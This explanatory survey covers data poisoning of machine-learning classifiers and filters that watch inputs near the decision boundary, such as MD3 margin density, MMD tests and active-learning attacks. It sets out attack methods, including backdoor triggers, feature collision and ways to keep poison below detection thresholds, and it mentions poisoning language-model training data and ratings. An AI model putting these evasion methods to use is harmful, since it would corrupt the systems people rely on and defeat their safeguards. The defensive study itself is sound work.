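# Detecting and discarding malicious training samples by monitoring inputs near the decision boundary

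## Poisoned training samples and the decision boundary

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. Developers train most models on material they did not write and cannot read in full, such as web pages, user reports, and emails that recipients marked as spam. Anyone who can add to that material can add examples that change what the trained model does. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces the first known attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms. An attack on spam filters followed in 2008.

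One defence against poisoning is to filter the training data, which is called data sanitization. Some filters monitor inputs near the model's decision boundary, which are the hardest to classify. Others compare a sample's label with those of nearby samples, look for outliers, or examine the model's internal workings. The success of any of these filters depends on where the poisoned samples lie relative to the boundary, which varies considerably between attacks.

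### A boundary and how one point moves it

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Many classifiers compute a score for every class and pick the highest. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (Miller, Xiang and Kesidis, 2019) defines the decision boundary between two classes as the set of inputs where those two classes tie for the highest score. If there are only two classes, a single score is enough. The classifier outputs +1 when the score is above zero and −1 when it is below zero, and the boundary is where the score equals zero. Training means choosing the classifier's parameters to minimise a loss, which measures how badly the scores fit the labels.

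In a small example, the training set is four points in the plane. The points (2, 1) and (2, −1) have the label +1, and the points (−2, 1) and (−2, −1) have the label −1. A linear classifier gives the point (x₁, x₂) the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, and training sets w₁, w₂ and b. Under the squared loss, a point with label y adds (y − score)² to the total loss. The best fit is the score x₁/2, which matches all four labels, so the total loss is zero. The decision boundary is the vertical line x₁ = 0.

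The margin of a point is its label times its score. A point with a positive margin is on the correct side of the boundary, and a larger margin means it is further from the boundary. All four points have a margin of 1. The margin region is the band around the boundary where the classifier is uncertain. If we define it as scores between −0.5 and 0.5, it is the strip between x₁ = −1 and x₁ = 1, which contains none of the four points.

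An attacker adds one point, (4, 0), with the label −1. Under the old classifier, its score is 2, its margin is −2, and its loss is (−1 − 2)² = 9. Retraining on all five points changes the best-fit score to x₁/6 − 1/3, with a total loss of 4. The boundary moves to x₁ = 2, where it passes through the two genuine positive points. If the attacker had instead put the point at (0, 0), on the old boundary, with the same label, the boundary would have moved only to x₁ = 0.4.

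In the example's retrained classifier, the two genuine positives have a score of 0, the poisoned point has 1/3, and the genuine negatives have −2/3. A filter that discarded the points closest to the boundary would remove two genuine samples before the poisoned one. Checking for points on the wrong side of the boundary would work better in this case, since only the poisoned point has a negative margin.

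The effect of a poisoned point also depends on the loss. The squared loss is very sensitive to distant points. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), is zero when the margin is at least 1 and grows linearly as the margin falls below 1. Under the hinge loss, the single point at (4, 0) does not move the original boundary, but two copies of it make the best-fitting linear classifier output −1 for every input.

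### What the attacker can do and know

A threat model states what the attacker can change, what the attacker knows, and what the defender knows. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or alters some training samples but may not control their labels. NIST gives the example of malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform but antivirus software supplies the label. An attacker who can't set the labels has to use clean-label poison, which consists of samples whose labels look correct to a human.

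The poison fraction, written ε, is the number of poisoned samples divided by the number of clean ones. In the toy example it was 1/4, which is very large. In the survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) instead measure poison as a share of the whole training set and class anything up to 10% as small, which corresponds to an ε of up to about 11%. Attacks on web data work with far less. According to earlier research cited in *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), an attacker could have poisoned 0.01% of LAION-400M, a large public collection of captioned images, for about $60 by buying expired web domains that the collection still pointed to.

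An attacker may also be unable to control which samples enter the training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied an attacker who can only post comments on other people's web pages. They found comment sections on 3.4% of crawled pages. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the usual quality filters. Multiplying the three rates gives a chance of about 0.13%, or one success for about every 750 pages. The attack could still work, because posting can be automated and a few hundred documents can be enough to poison a language model.

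Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the training data, the model and its settings. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about them, and typically designs the poison on a substitute model, hoping it will also work on the real one. An adaptive attacker also knows which filter is in use and designs the poison to evade it, so a filter that does well against off-the-shelf poison can fail badly against an adaptive attacker. The defender usually knows much less. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026), a recent filtering method, assumes that the defender has the mix of clean and poisoned data but does not know how many samples are poisoned, which input the attacker is targeting, or what kind of attack it is.

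### Three kinds of attack

An availability attack tries to raise the model's error on ordinary inputs until it is useless. The simplest version flips labels. The attack on spam filters was subtler. The attacker sent spam full of words from legitimate mail, so that the retrained filter began to reject legitimate mail. Poisoned points like these tend to sit deep inside the wrong class's region, as (4, 0) did, because they shift the boundary most from there. The inputs they cause to be misclassified can be elsewhere. *Explaining Vulnerabilities to Adversarial Machine Learning through Visual Analytics* (Ma, Xie and colleagues, 2019) works through a spam-filter case in which the innocent emails whose classification flipped were very close to the boundary, while the poisoned emails overlapped heavily with both classes. A cluster of points near the boundary may therefore consist of innocent samples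 affected by the attack.

A targeted attack tries to make the model misclassify one or a few chosen inputs without affecting its other predictions. Overall accuracy barely changes, so the routine performance checks that usually reveal an availability attack are of little help. One common method is feature collision. Before classifying an input, a neural network turns it into a vector of features, which is a point in feature space. The attacker starts with an ordinary image x from the class that the model should wrongly assign to the target z, and looks for a small alteration δ that minimises ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(z)‖², where φ is the map from images to features. The altered image still looks like x to a person, and its label is correct, but its features are close to those of z. These samples cluster around the target in feature space, among points of a different class, and retraining shifts the decision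 boundary so that this small region is assigned to the class of x. A sample's position is less useful for detecting gradient matching, another method, which chooses alterations so that training on the poison changes the model's parameters in the same direction as training on the target with the wrong label would.

A backdoor attack makes the model misbehave only when an input contains a chosen pattern, the trigger. In BadNets, the 2017 attack that began this line of work, the attacker put a small patch on some training images and changed their labels to a target class. The toy example shows why this is hard to notice. Give every point a third coordinate, equal to 1 if it has the trigger and 0 otherwise, and add one poisoned point at (2, 0, 1) with the label −1. The best fit under the squared loss becomes x₁/2 − 2x₃, with zero loss. The boundary for inputs without the trigger does not move.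 Adding the trigger to any of the positive points would flip its prediction to −1, and the poisoned point itself has a margin of 1, the same as every clean point. In real networks, the trigger often predicts the label so reliably that backdoor samples end up further from the boundary than clean ones, so a filter that searches close to the boundary can miss them.

### Adversarial examples are something else

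Poisoning is easy to confuse with the use of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a finished model without changing the model itself. For instance, a few stickers on a road sign can cause a vision system to misread it. Miller and colleagues describe the attacker pushing an input across the boundary from one class's region into another's. An attacker who wants the smallest possible change will stop just past the boundary, so adversarial examples often fall in the margin region. Some methods are instead designed to produce the most confident mistake possible, so their examples may fall outside it.

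Poisoning and evasion attacks overlap when a system retrains on the inputs it receives in use. NIST gives the example of a detector of attacks on industrial plants. Operators often retrain such detectors on recent sensor readings because the plant's normal behaviour drifts, and an attacker who imitates corrupted sensors during that period can teach the detector to ignore the real attack later. The effect of retraining on an adversarial example depends on its label. If the system stores the example with the fooled model's wrong answer, the example becomes a poisoned sample. If a person corrects the label first, the same input may help, because developers train on correctly labelled adversarial examples to make models harder to fool. This technique, called adversarial training, usually reduces accuracy on clean data somewhat.

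### The general form of a filter

Nearly every filter scores each sample and acts on those whose scores pass a threshold. The score might be the distance to the boundary, the number of nearby samples with a different label, or the loss during training. RONI, an early method for spam filters, used the most direct score, the sample's effect on accuracy. It trained the filter with and without the sample and rejected the sample if including it lowered accuracy. This requires trustworthy test data and a lot of retraining.

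The threshold is hard to set because the right value depends on how much of the data is poisoned, which the defender does not know. Some filters remove a fixed percentage. *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for images paired with text, instead uses the agreement among several rankings of the same data to decide how much to remove. Removing more data can catch more poison but can also make the model less accurate. When Han and colleagues compared defences against backdoors, only one rival suppressed the attacks significantly better than their own, and it discarded so much data that the final model's accuracy fell below 50%.

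A defender can discard a flagged sample, relabel it, or send it to a person for review. However, human reviewers can miss many poisoned samples. Han and colleagues cite a test in which 48 professional annotators inspected samples from 16 attacks and missed over 86% of those with altered images but unchanged labels. Review also takes time. NIST describes a commercial phishing-page detector that passes uncertain cases to security analysts. Among 4,600 such cases, researchers identified 100 adversarial examples, about 2%.

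A filter can act at three points. On arrival, it can check each new sample or batch with a model that the defender trained on earlier data. This is the safest point if the earlier data was clean, because the poison has not yet moved the boundary. Before training, the filter can examine the full dataset, but any model it uses for reference may have learned from the same poison. During training, it can track how each sample's loss or gradient changes and drop suspect samples. Other defences inspect or repair the finished model, or screen the inputs it receives in use, but these do not filter training data.

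### Error rates when poison is rare

A filter's true positive rate is the share of poisoned samples that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean samples that it flags. If only a small fraction of the training set is poisoned, most of the samples flagged by a filter with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5% will be clean.

Suppose the set holds 1,000,000 samples, of which 1,000 are poisoned.

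| | Poisoned | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| In the training set | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Flagged | 950 | 49,950 |
| Kept | 50 | 949,050 |

The filter flags 50,900 samples, and under 2% of them are poisoned. If clean data is plentiful, discarding all of them may be acceptable. If a person reviews each flagged sample, they will read more than 50 harmless ones for every poisoned one. For even half of the flagged samples to be poisoned, the false positive rate would have to drop to about 0.1%. The filter also leaves 50 poisoned samples in the training set, which may be enough for the attack to work.

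Real filters can do much worse than this imaginary one. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned samples with 5,040 harmless ones in a set of mathematics exercises for training a language model, then tested several anomaly detectors and a language model acting as judge. The anomaly detectors were set to flag 2% of the data, matching the true share of poison, which a real defender wouldn't know. Most configurations caught no poison. The best reached an F1 score of 0.378. F1 combines the share of poison caught with the share of flagged samples that are poison, and a perfect score is 1.

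People also try to poison training data outside the laboratory. In January 2026, Futurism reported on Poison Fountain, an availability attack run by volunteers whose stated aim is to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems." Website owners link to the project's material or forward automated visitors to it, so that the programs collecting training data for AI companies pick up text and code with deliberate mistakes. The service generates new material for every request, so there is no fixed list of bad files to block.

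Zhang and colleagues examined Poison Fountain's output by hand and found defects in 66.5% of the code samples, mostly broken logic and misuse of real programming interfaces. They ran the code through the public filtering procedure for the training data of StarCoder2, a family of language models that write code. The procedure removed 6.4% of the poisoned code and 5.0% of raw code from GitHub. That is barely better than discarding samples at random, though its designers meant it to remove badly formed code, not sabotage. Fourteen of the project's documents had reached Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on, in the first half of 2026. Zhang and colleagues trained no models on the material, so their study doesn't show whether it does any damage.

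## Monitoring the number of inputs close to the boundary

Spam filters and malware detectors go out of date because spammers and malware authors keep changing what they send. Researchers call this change in the data concept drift, and the usual remedy is to retrain the model on recent samples. *Trident* (2026), a paper on malware detection, describes the common routine in which experts periodically label new samples, often the ones that look least familiar (a form of active learning), and developers retrain the classifier on them. Each round of retraining gives an attacker another chance to plant poisoned samples.

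In *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, Sethi and Kantardzic (2017) estimated that labelling just 0.5% of the posts on Twitter would cost $50,000 a day and occupy 350 people. They chose margin density as a warning sign because it needs no labels. Margin density is the share of incoming inputs that fall in the margin region, where the classifier is uncertain. If many more or far fewer inputs start to fall there, the data have probably changed in a way that affects the classifier's predictions. They designed their method, Margin Density Drift Detection (MD3), for drift of any origin and tried it on security data, but not on deliberately poisoned streams.

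### How MD3 works

The margin region is easiest to define for a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier trained to find the boundary with the widest band around it while allowing a few training samples inside the band. A linear SVM gives an input x the score w·x + b, scaled so that the edges of the band are at −1 and +1. An input is in the margin region if |w·x + b| ≤ 1, and the margin density is the fraction of all inputs that are in this region.

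Other classifiers need a substitute. If the model outputs a probability for each of two classes, an input is in the margin region when the two probabilities differ by no more than a set amount. Sethi and Kantardzic set this to 0.5, so neither class can have a probability above 0.75. A single decision tree may output only a label, so they trained 20 trees, each on a random half of the features, and applied the same rule to the trees' averaged output. MD3 works best with models that spread their weight over many features, because a change in some features then causes disagreement. It did not detect the drift in a set of phishing data when used with a logistic regression that relied on only a few features.

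Before deployment, MD3 splits the labelled training data into several parts, trains on all but one, and records the margin density and accuracy on the part left out. It repeats this for each part and averages the results to get the reference density and reference accuracy. The standard deviations, σ_ref for density and σ_acc for accuracy, measure how much each usually varies.

Once the classifier is running, MD3 updates the density with every input:

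MD_t = λ · MD_{t−1} + (1 − λ) · S_t, where λ = (N − 1)/N.

S_t is 1 if the input is in the margin region and 0 otherwise. N determines how quickly older inputs lose influence. The method raises an alarm when MD_t differs from the reference density by more than θ · σ_ref. The defender chooses θ, usually between 0 and 3, and a lower value makes the alarm more sensitive. The experiments used θ = 2.

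MD3 needs labels only after it raises an alarm. An expert then labels the next batch of inputs, and MD3 measures the current classifier's accuracy on them. If accuracy is more than θ · σ_acc below the reference, MD3 confirms the drift, retrains the classifier on the new labelled batch and calculates new reference values from it. Otherwise it treats the alarm as false and discards the labels. MD3 does not pick out individual samples for removal, so a defender looking for poisoned samples would still have to search the inputs that arrived around the time of the alarm.

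### Results on drifting data

Sethi and Kantardzic first created drift artificially in six public datasets, including handwritten digits, wines and bank customers. Halfway through each stream, they swapped values among the most informative quarter of the features for one class. On the wine data, this cut the accuracy of the old classifier from 100% to 67.6%. MD3 detected the change in all six streams, with one false alarm. They compared MD3 with a detector that does not use the classifier and instead measures changes in the distribution of each feature with the Hellinger distance. That detector also found all six changes but raised six false alarms. When they swapped values among the least informative features instead, which barely affected accuracy, MD3 raised no alarms and the feature-based detector raised 12.

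They then used four security datasets that already contained drift: two of spam, one of phishing websites and one of network intrusions. The table gives results for the SVM version of MD3. "All labels" is a detector that uses the true label of every input.

| Stream | Accuracy, never retrained | Accuracy, all labels | Accuracy, MD3 | Accuracy, feature-based | False alarms, MD3 | False alarms, feature-based |
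|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 57.5% | 90.6% | 87.3% | 80.7% | 1 | 1 |
| SpamAssassin | 67.0% | 92.8% | 92.8% | 92.6% | 1 | 3 |
| Phishing | 86.9% | 92.9% | 91.7% | 92.8% | 0 | 2 |
| Network intrusion | 79.6% | 90.1% | 89.4% | 87.2% | 0 | 1 |

MD3 performed almost as well as the fully labelled detector while requesting labels for only 5% to 19% of each stream. It raised two false alarms in total, compared with seven for the feature-based detector. On the phishing data, however, it signalled one change where the fully labelled detector found two, so MD3 probably missed one.

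### How slow attacks stay below the threshold

Suppose the reference density is 0.10 and an alarm sounds if the density leaves the range 0.08 to 0.12. A clean batch of 10,000 inputs has 1,000 in the margin region. If an attacker adds 300 points there, the density becomes 1,300/10,300, or 0.126, and the alarm sounds. In MD3's running version with N = 10,000, 300 margin points in a row would raise the density from 0.10 to about 0.127, which would also set off the alarm.

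If the attacker adds only 100 points, the density is 1,100/10,100, or 0.109, which doesn't trigger the alarm. The attacker can add up to 227 points to a batch without triggering it. Over ten batches, that makes 2,270 poisoned samples, more than seven times as many as in the single batch that was caught. The threshold limits how fast the attacker can add points near the boundary, but not how many they can add in total. Even 100 points make up about 1% of the batch, and in their 2008 attack on spam filters, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues needed to control only 1% of the training messages to make the SpamBayes filter useless.

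A tighter threshold helps somewhat. If the clean inputs are independent, the density of a 10,000-input batch has a standard deviation of 0.003. An alarm set at two standard deviations, outside 0.094 to 0.106, would catch the 100 points. It would still miss an attack that added 67 or fewer per batch, and it would go off by chance for about one clean batch in 20. Clean traffic also varies from day to day, which would add more false alarms.

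The attacker can also hide many poisoned inputs by adding ordinary ones far from the boundary. Adding 534 of these to the 300 poisoned inputs brings the density back to just under 0.12. A defender might also reset the reference after every batch that triggers no alarm, to keep up with gradual change. The attacker could then raise the density by 0.02 per batch and reach 0.20 after five batches undetected. MD3 avoids this problem by resetting its reference only after labels confirm a drop in accuracy.

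### Poison that leaves margin density unchanged

Many poisoned samples never enter the margin region. In the toy example, margin density would have counted the point at (0, 0) but missed the one at (4, 0), which moved the boundary far more.

Sethi and Kantardzic found the same weakness in a test with synthetic data. They changed all the features at once, so that many inputs landed far from the boundary on the wrong side. The SVM's error rose by 50 percentage points, while its margin density changed by only 0.05. They regard such changes as rare in practice, which is reasonable for natural drift but less so for an attacker, who can choose where to put the points.

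Margin density is also computed without labels. If an attacker flips the labels of ordinary samples, the inputs do not change, so the density stays the same until the classifier is retrained. The documented attempt to skew Google's spam filter used false labels. According to Securelist, a site run by the security company Kaspersky, advanced spam groups marked large amounts of spam as "not spam" to contaminate the training data. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, called this "model skewing" and described it as the most common type of poisoning attack that he and his colleagues observed. The spam itself could have been typical, in which case monitoring the inputs would not have detected the attack, but checking who was submitting the labels, and how many, might have.

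Targeted and backdoor attacks are also a problem for MD3 because they barely affect overall accuracy. Even if the poison raised the margin density enough to trigger an alarm, the classifier would probably pass the accuracy check, and MD3 would treat the alarm as false.

An attacker may even want false alarms, since each one makes the defender obtain a batch of labels. Sethi and Kantardzic warned that an attacker could exploit an overly sensitive detector to increase labeling costs or manipulate what the model learns. The follow-up paper *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) argued that most drift detectors are open to manipulation because they treat drift as independent of the classifier, while an attacker studies the classifier and responds to it.

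### Tests on the whole input distribution

Instead of counting inputs in one region, a defender can compare all recent inputs with a clean reference set. A two-sample test asks whether two sets of data could have come from the same distribution. One widely used version measures the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It relies on a kernel k(x, y), a function that scores how similar two inputs are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical inputs and approaches 0 for distant ones. For clean inputs x and x′ and recent inputs y and y′, the statistic is

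MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where E is the average over random pairs. If both sets come from the same distribution, the three averages cancel out. If they differ, inputs resemble others from their own set more than those from the other set, and the result is positive. To decide how large is too large, the defender pools the two sets, reshuffles them many times and recalculates the statistic each time. The test sounds an alarm if the original value exceeds, say, 95% of the reshuffled ones.

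Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, applied this test to inputs altered to fool a trained model, not to training data. They used handwritten digits, Android apps and medical measurements. With batches of 50 adversarial inputs, the test detected most attacks in all 200 repetitions. It took 100 inputs to detect an attack that changed about 20 pixels per digit image, and even 500 were not enough to detect one that changed about one pixel. Grosse and colleagues also noted that the test cannot identify which inputs in a batch are adversarial.

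The test was less effective on harder images. Carlini and Wagner, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), tried it on CIFAR, a collection of small colour photographs, and it failed to detect their attack even with 10,000 images. Gao, Liu and colleagues, in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (2020), reproduced the failure and traced it to how earlier researchers had used the test. A Gaussian kernel on raw pixels measures the similarity of photographs poorly, and they had not tuned its width σ. Adversarial inputs may also depend on one another, for example when an attacker makes several from the same photograph, which invalidates the reshuffling step. Gao and colleagues compared the classifier's internal features instead of pixels, tuned the kernel to maximise detection, and replaced the reshuffling with a method that allows for dependence. Their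 version could distinguish adversarial from natural images.

This improved test still needs fairly large batches. In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) found that it detected 91% of batches of 100 adversarial images, 78% of batches of 50 and 59% of batches of 20. They argue that MMD mainly responds to a shift in the average, whereas adversarial inputs often differ in how widely their features spread and how much those features change when random noise is added. Their own test measures both of these differences. It detected nearly every batch of ten images when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 4 of its 255 brightness levels. They also tested mixed batches in which as few as 20% of the images were adversarial.

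Poison is usually much rarer than that, which makes it harder to detect with MMD. If a share ρ of the recent inputs is poisoned and the rest are clean, the expected MMD² is ρ² times its value for pure poison, so at 1% the signal is 10,000 times weaker. Random variation in the statistic shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of inputs, so a test that needs 50 purely poisoned inputs would need about 500,000 inputs at a share of 1%. A different kernel or set of features can make pure poison easier to detect, but it does not remove the ρ² factor.

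### Telling an attack from honest change

An alarm from any of these methods means the data have changed. The cause could be an attacker, a new product launch or a holiday. Zhou and colleagues note that harmless shifts can also set off their test.

*Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) distinguishes valid drift, which a model should follow, from adversarial drift, which an attacker fakes by injecting data. The attacker may inject isolated corrupted samples or a group that forms a coherent pattern. Groups are harder to dismiss as noise because they look like a genuine new trend. They can make the model adapt to a false trend when the data is stable, or delay or cancel its adaptation to a real change by pulling the model in the opposite direction. They can also waste the labelling budget, even if the expert recognises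 every corrupted sample.

To separate the two kinds of drift, Korycki and Krawczyk assume that a valid change becomes increasingly common as the stream continues, while attacks are intermittent and make up a small share of the data. This assumption is plausible for a burst of poisoned samples, but a patient attacker could imitate a gradual trend.

Their detector is a small neural network called a restricted Boltzmann machine, which learns to compress recent samples and reconstruct them. A rising reconstruction error suggests that new samples no longer resemble the old ones. The detector fits a trend line to the average error over successive small batches, then tests whether one batch's trend helps to predict the next. If it doesn't, the detector signals drift. Two additions are meant to keep poisoned samples from corrupting the detector itself. One limits how much samples with extreme losses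 can change the network's parameters, and the other switches off input units that appear to carry noise.

Korycki and Krawczyk compared their detector with five existing ones on six synthetic and six real data streams. For isolated poison, they gave between 5% and 25% of the samples a random wrong label. For coherent poison, they inserted between 10 and 100 artificial groups of 250 samples each. Their detector ranked first on all 12 streams under both attacks, and with enough artificial groups, the classifiers relying on the other detectors did worse than random guessing. The robustness scores are hard to interpret because the paper's formula defines a loss, while its tables treat higher numbers as better. The five competitors did not include MD3. More importantly, the attacks were generic, so the experiments did not test an adaptive attacker who designed the poison to be easy to reconstruct.

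Later work gives reasons for caution about drift detectors in general. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, constructed data streams that drift without setting off commonly used detectors. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, found that attacks on malware classifiers work differently against drift detectors. A defender therefore has to test the detector separately from the classifier.

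### Filtering the stream before each update

A model that updates after every sample can also screen each one on arrival and ignore those outside an allowed region. Whether this stops an attacker depends on the shape of the region, as Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, showed for logistic regression. Their attacker knows the filter and wants to move the model's parameters θ to a chosen target θ*. Each sample x with label y changes the parameters to

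θ + η · y · x / (1 + exp(y · θ·x)),

where η is the learning rate. Since η and the fraction are positive, every sample pushes the parameters in the direction of y · x. The attacker succeeds by finding samples that pass the filter and push towards θ*.

Poisoning is fast if the filter only limits the length of x. The filter accepts short vectors in any direction, so the attacker can always push the model straight toward the target θ*. The number of samples needed grows only logarithmically with the required precision, so halving the remaining distance to θ* takes a roughly constant number of extra samples.

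An attacker cannot poison a model if no combination of permitted samples pushes its parameters in the direction the attacker needs. The slab defence is one filter that can achieve this. It calculates the centre of each class, μ₊ and μ₋, from data known to be clean, and rejects a sample x with label y if |(μ₊ − μ₋)·(x − μ_y)| exceeds a threshold. This measures how far the sample is from its own class's centre along the line joining the two centres. With a tight enough threshold, every permitted sample pushes the parameters in the correct direction along that line, so an attacker cannot reverse the classifier with any number of samples.

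In intermediate cases, the permitted region contains samples that point in the direction the attacker needs but excludes very short ones. Poisoning may then be fast, slow or impossible. The same is true when the attacker supplies only the inputs and someone else labels them, because the labels determine which way each input pushes the model.

Clean samples also limit the attack, because they keep pushing the model back. Wang and colleagues illustrated this with two extreme cases. In both, the attacker adds one poisoned sample for every ten clean ones, and the filter limits only length. In the first, each input is a single number, 1 or −1, and its sign is the label. The model learns the whole rule from every clean sample, and the attacker cannot cause errors on more than 10% of the clean samples.

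In the second, inputs have 10,000 coordinates, and each clean sample carries information about only one of them. The attacker has a probability above 99% of being able to make the model wrong on at least half of the first million clean samples. About one in every 10,000 clean samples corrects a given coordinate, by at most 1. Over the same period, the attacker can send about 1,000 poisoned samples, each of which pushes every coordinate the wrong way by up to 0.01, or up to 10 per coordinate in total.

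Experiments on real data followed the same pattern. Wang and colleagues poisoned 10% of each stream and tested filters on tumour measurements, two sets of images and film reviews. Attacks did the least damage on the tumour data, which has only nine features, and the most on the reviews, where they could cause more errors than there were poisoned samples. The slab defence was the most effective filter overall. Error was usually lowest when the threshold discarded 10% or 30% of the clean samples. These results cover only linear models and attacks on overall accuracy, not neural networks or backdoors.

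### Recent work on models that keep retraining

Developers of malware detectors can retrain on a fixed schedule or only when a drift detector signals a change. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) compares the two, aiming to avoid unnecessary retraining. The choice also affects security, because a fixed schedule lets an attacker time poisoned samples for the next update, while drift-triggered retraining gives the attacker some control over when the update happens.

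*Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) describes poisoning as largely unexplored for neural networks that learn tasks one after another. Earlier defences dealt only with backdoors. The paper studies an attacker who poisons the data for a single task and has no access to the model.

Language models that learn from their users could be vulnerable to the trick spammers tried on Google. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on backdoors and hidden loyalties in AI systems, describes a hypothetical attack in which people repeatedly coax a chatbot into biased answers and then give those answers a thumbs up. If the developer trains on the ratings, the model's behaviour could shift gradually without anyone breaking into the company's systems. Monitoring prompts for unusual inputs would help little if the attackers asked ordinary questions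 and lied only in their ratings.

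## Active learning, which picks boundary points for labelling

Labelling is often the most expensive part of retraining a classifier, so developers may use active learning, which asks people to label only the samples expected to improve the model most. It usually selects the samples closest to the decision boundary. Margin density only counts these samples as a warning sign, whereas active learning sends them to a person for labelling and then adds them to the training set. An attacker who puts points on the boundary can therefore be fairly sure the model will train on them.

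### How an active learner chooses samples

An active learner starts with a small labelled set and a large pool of unlabelled samples. It trains a classifier, picks a sample from the pool, asks a person for the label, and retrains with the new sample included. This repeats until the labelling budget runs out. Settles (2010), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, describes uncertainty sampling as perhaps the simplest and most common way to pick. For a linear classifier with two classes and a pool U, the rule is

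x* = argmin |w·x + b| over all x in U,

which means the sample whose score is closest to zero. If the model outputs a probability P(y|x) for each class, and ŷ₁ and ŷ₂ are its two most likely classes, there are three common versions:

- Least confidence picks the x with the lowest P(ŷ₁|x).
- Margin sampling picks the x with the smallest gap, P(ŷ₁|x) − P(ŷ₂|x).
- Entropy sampling picks the x with the highest −Σ P(y|x) log P(y|x), summed over all classes.

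With two classes, all three rules pick the sample whose probabilities are closest to 50:50. With more classes, they can pick different samples. If one sample has probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and another has 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, margin sampling picks the first and the other two rules pick the second.

Active learning can greatly reduce the number of labels a classifier needs. In an artificial example with two overlapping classes, Settles trained one classifier on 30 randomly chosen points and another on 30 points chosen by uncertainty sampling. The first was 70% accurate and the second 90%. On real documents about baseball and hockey, accuracy after 30 labels was 73% with random selection and 81% with uncertainty sampling.

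### Why boundary points suit an attacker

A point exactly on the decision boundary is at least as uncertain as any genuine sample. Suppose a learner picks the 100 most uncertain samples from a pool of a million, and an attacker has added 100 points on the boundary. These points make up only 0.01% of the pool, but they use up the whole labelling budget. Even if their labels do no harm, the model learns nothing about the genuine data in that round.

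The labels may also be unreliable. Settles recounts a 1992 experiment in which a learner generated images of handwritten characters for people to label. Many of the images were hybrids that nobody could recognise. Points between two classes are often ambiguous in this way, so a labeller may have to guess.

An attacker can do damage even if no label is wrong. In the earlier four-point example, the boundary between the two positive and two negative points was x₁ = 0. Suppose this is also the true dividing line, and an attacker adds (0, 3) to the pool. Uncertainty sampling selects this point because its score is zero, and either label is defensible because the point lies on the true line. If the labeller chooses +1, the best fit under the squared loss becomes x₁/2 + 3x₂/14 + 1/14. The boundary then leans about 23 degrees from the vertical, and a genuine negative at (−1, 3) ends up on the positive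 side. If the labeller chooses −1, the boundary leans just as far the other way.

### Experiments on two-class data

*Adversarial Active Learning* (Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2014) argued that security systems need active learning more than most, but that it also adds new weaknesses. A different group tested this with a linear SVM. *Adversarial Learning* (Miller, Hu and colleagues, 2017) objected that the 2014 attack seemed to depend on labellers making mistakes, and presented one that did not.

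Their attacker knows the labelled data, the pool and the current classifier, and adds one point to the pool before each label. To find candidates, the attacker moves every existing sample straight onto the boundary:

x′ = x − (w·x + b) · w / ‖w‖².

The attacker then adds the candidate that would help the learner least, as measured by its expected utility:

U(x) = Σ P(y|x) · A(x, y), summed over both possible labels y.

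A(x, y) is the average probability that the classifier would give to the correct labels of all the samples if it were retrained with x labelled as y. For samples whose labels are unknown, the calculation uses the current classifier's probabilities instead.

The first dataset was two overlapping clouds of points in the plane, centred on (2, 0) and (−2, 0). The learner started with five labelled points from each class and had 190 more in the pool. Every label agreed with the best possible boundary, the vertical axis. In a single run with uncertainty sampling, the learner selected the attacker's point every time, and after nine labels the boundary was visibly tilted. Over ten runs, the attack raised the error for about the first 15 labels, and then the learner recovered. Once the boundary was nearly right, more points on it may even have helped refine it. Miller and colleagues expected that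 wrong labels would have made the damage last.

The second dataset contained images of handwritten fives and sixes, each with 784 pixels. The starting set and pool were the same size as before. Some of the attacker's images looked like a five and a six superimposed. An SVM trained on the full dataset labelled them instead of a person. The attack delayed learning much more than it had in two dimensions.

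### Comparing selection strategies

Miller and colleagues compared uncertainty sampling with three alternatives. The first picks the sample with the highest expected utility, which is closely related to picking the sample that should reduce future errors the most. The second picks at random. The third uses expected utility with probability p and uncertainty sampling otherwise. They plotted test error curves averaged over ten runs and described the differences in words. On the digits, the strategies compared as follows.

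| Strategy | Without the attack | With the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty sampling | Best | Worst |
| Highest expected utility | Fastest early progress, but a worse final boundary | Fastest early progress, but a worse final boundary |
| Random | Poor | Good |
| Mixed | Similar for p of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 | Better as p rises from 0.25 to 0.75 |

Expected utility alone produced a worse boundary on both datasets. On the two-dimensional data, it selected too many samples from one class, and adding some uncertainty sampling corrected this imbalance. At p = 0.75, the learner used uncertainty sampling for about a quarter of its choices, so the attacker's points took up far less of the labelling budget. The error on the digits then fell quickly and steadily despite the attack.

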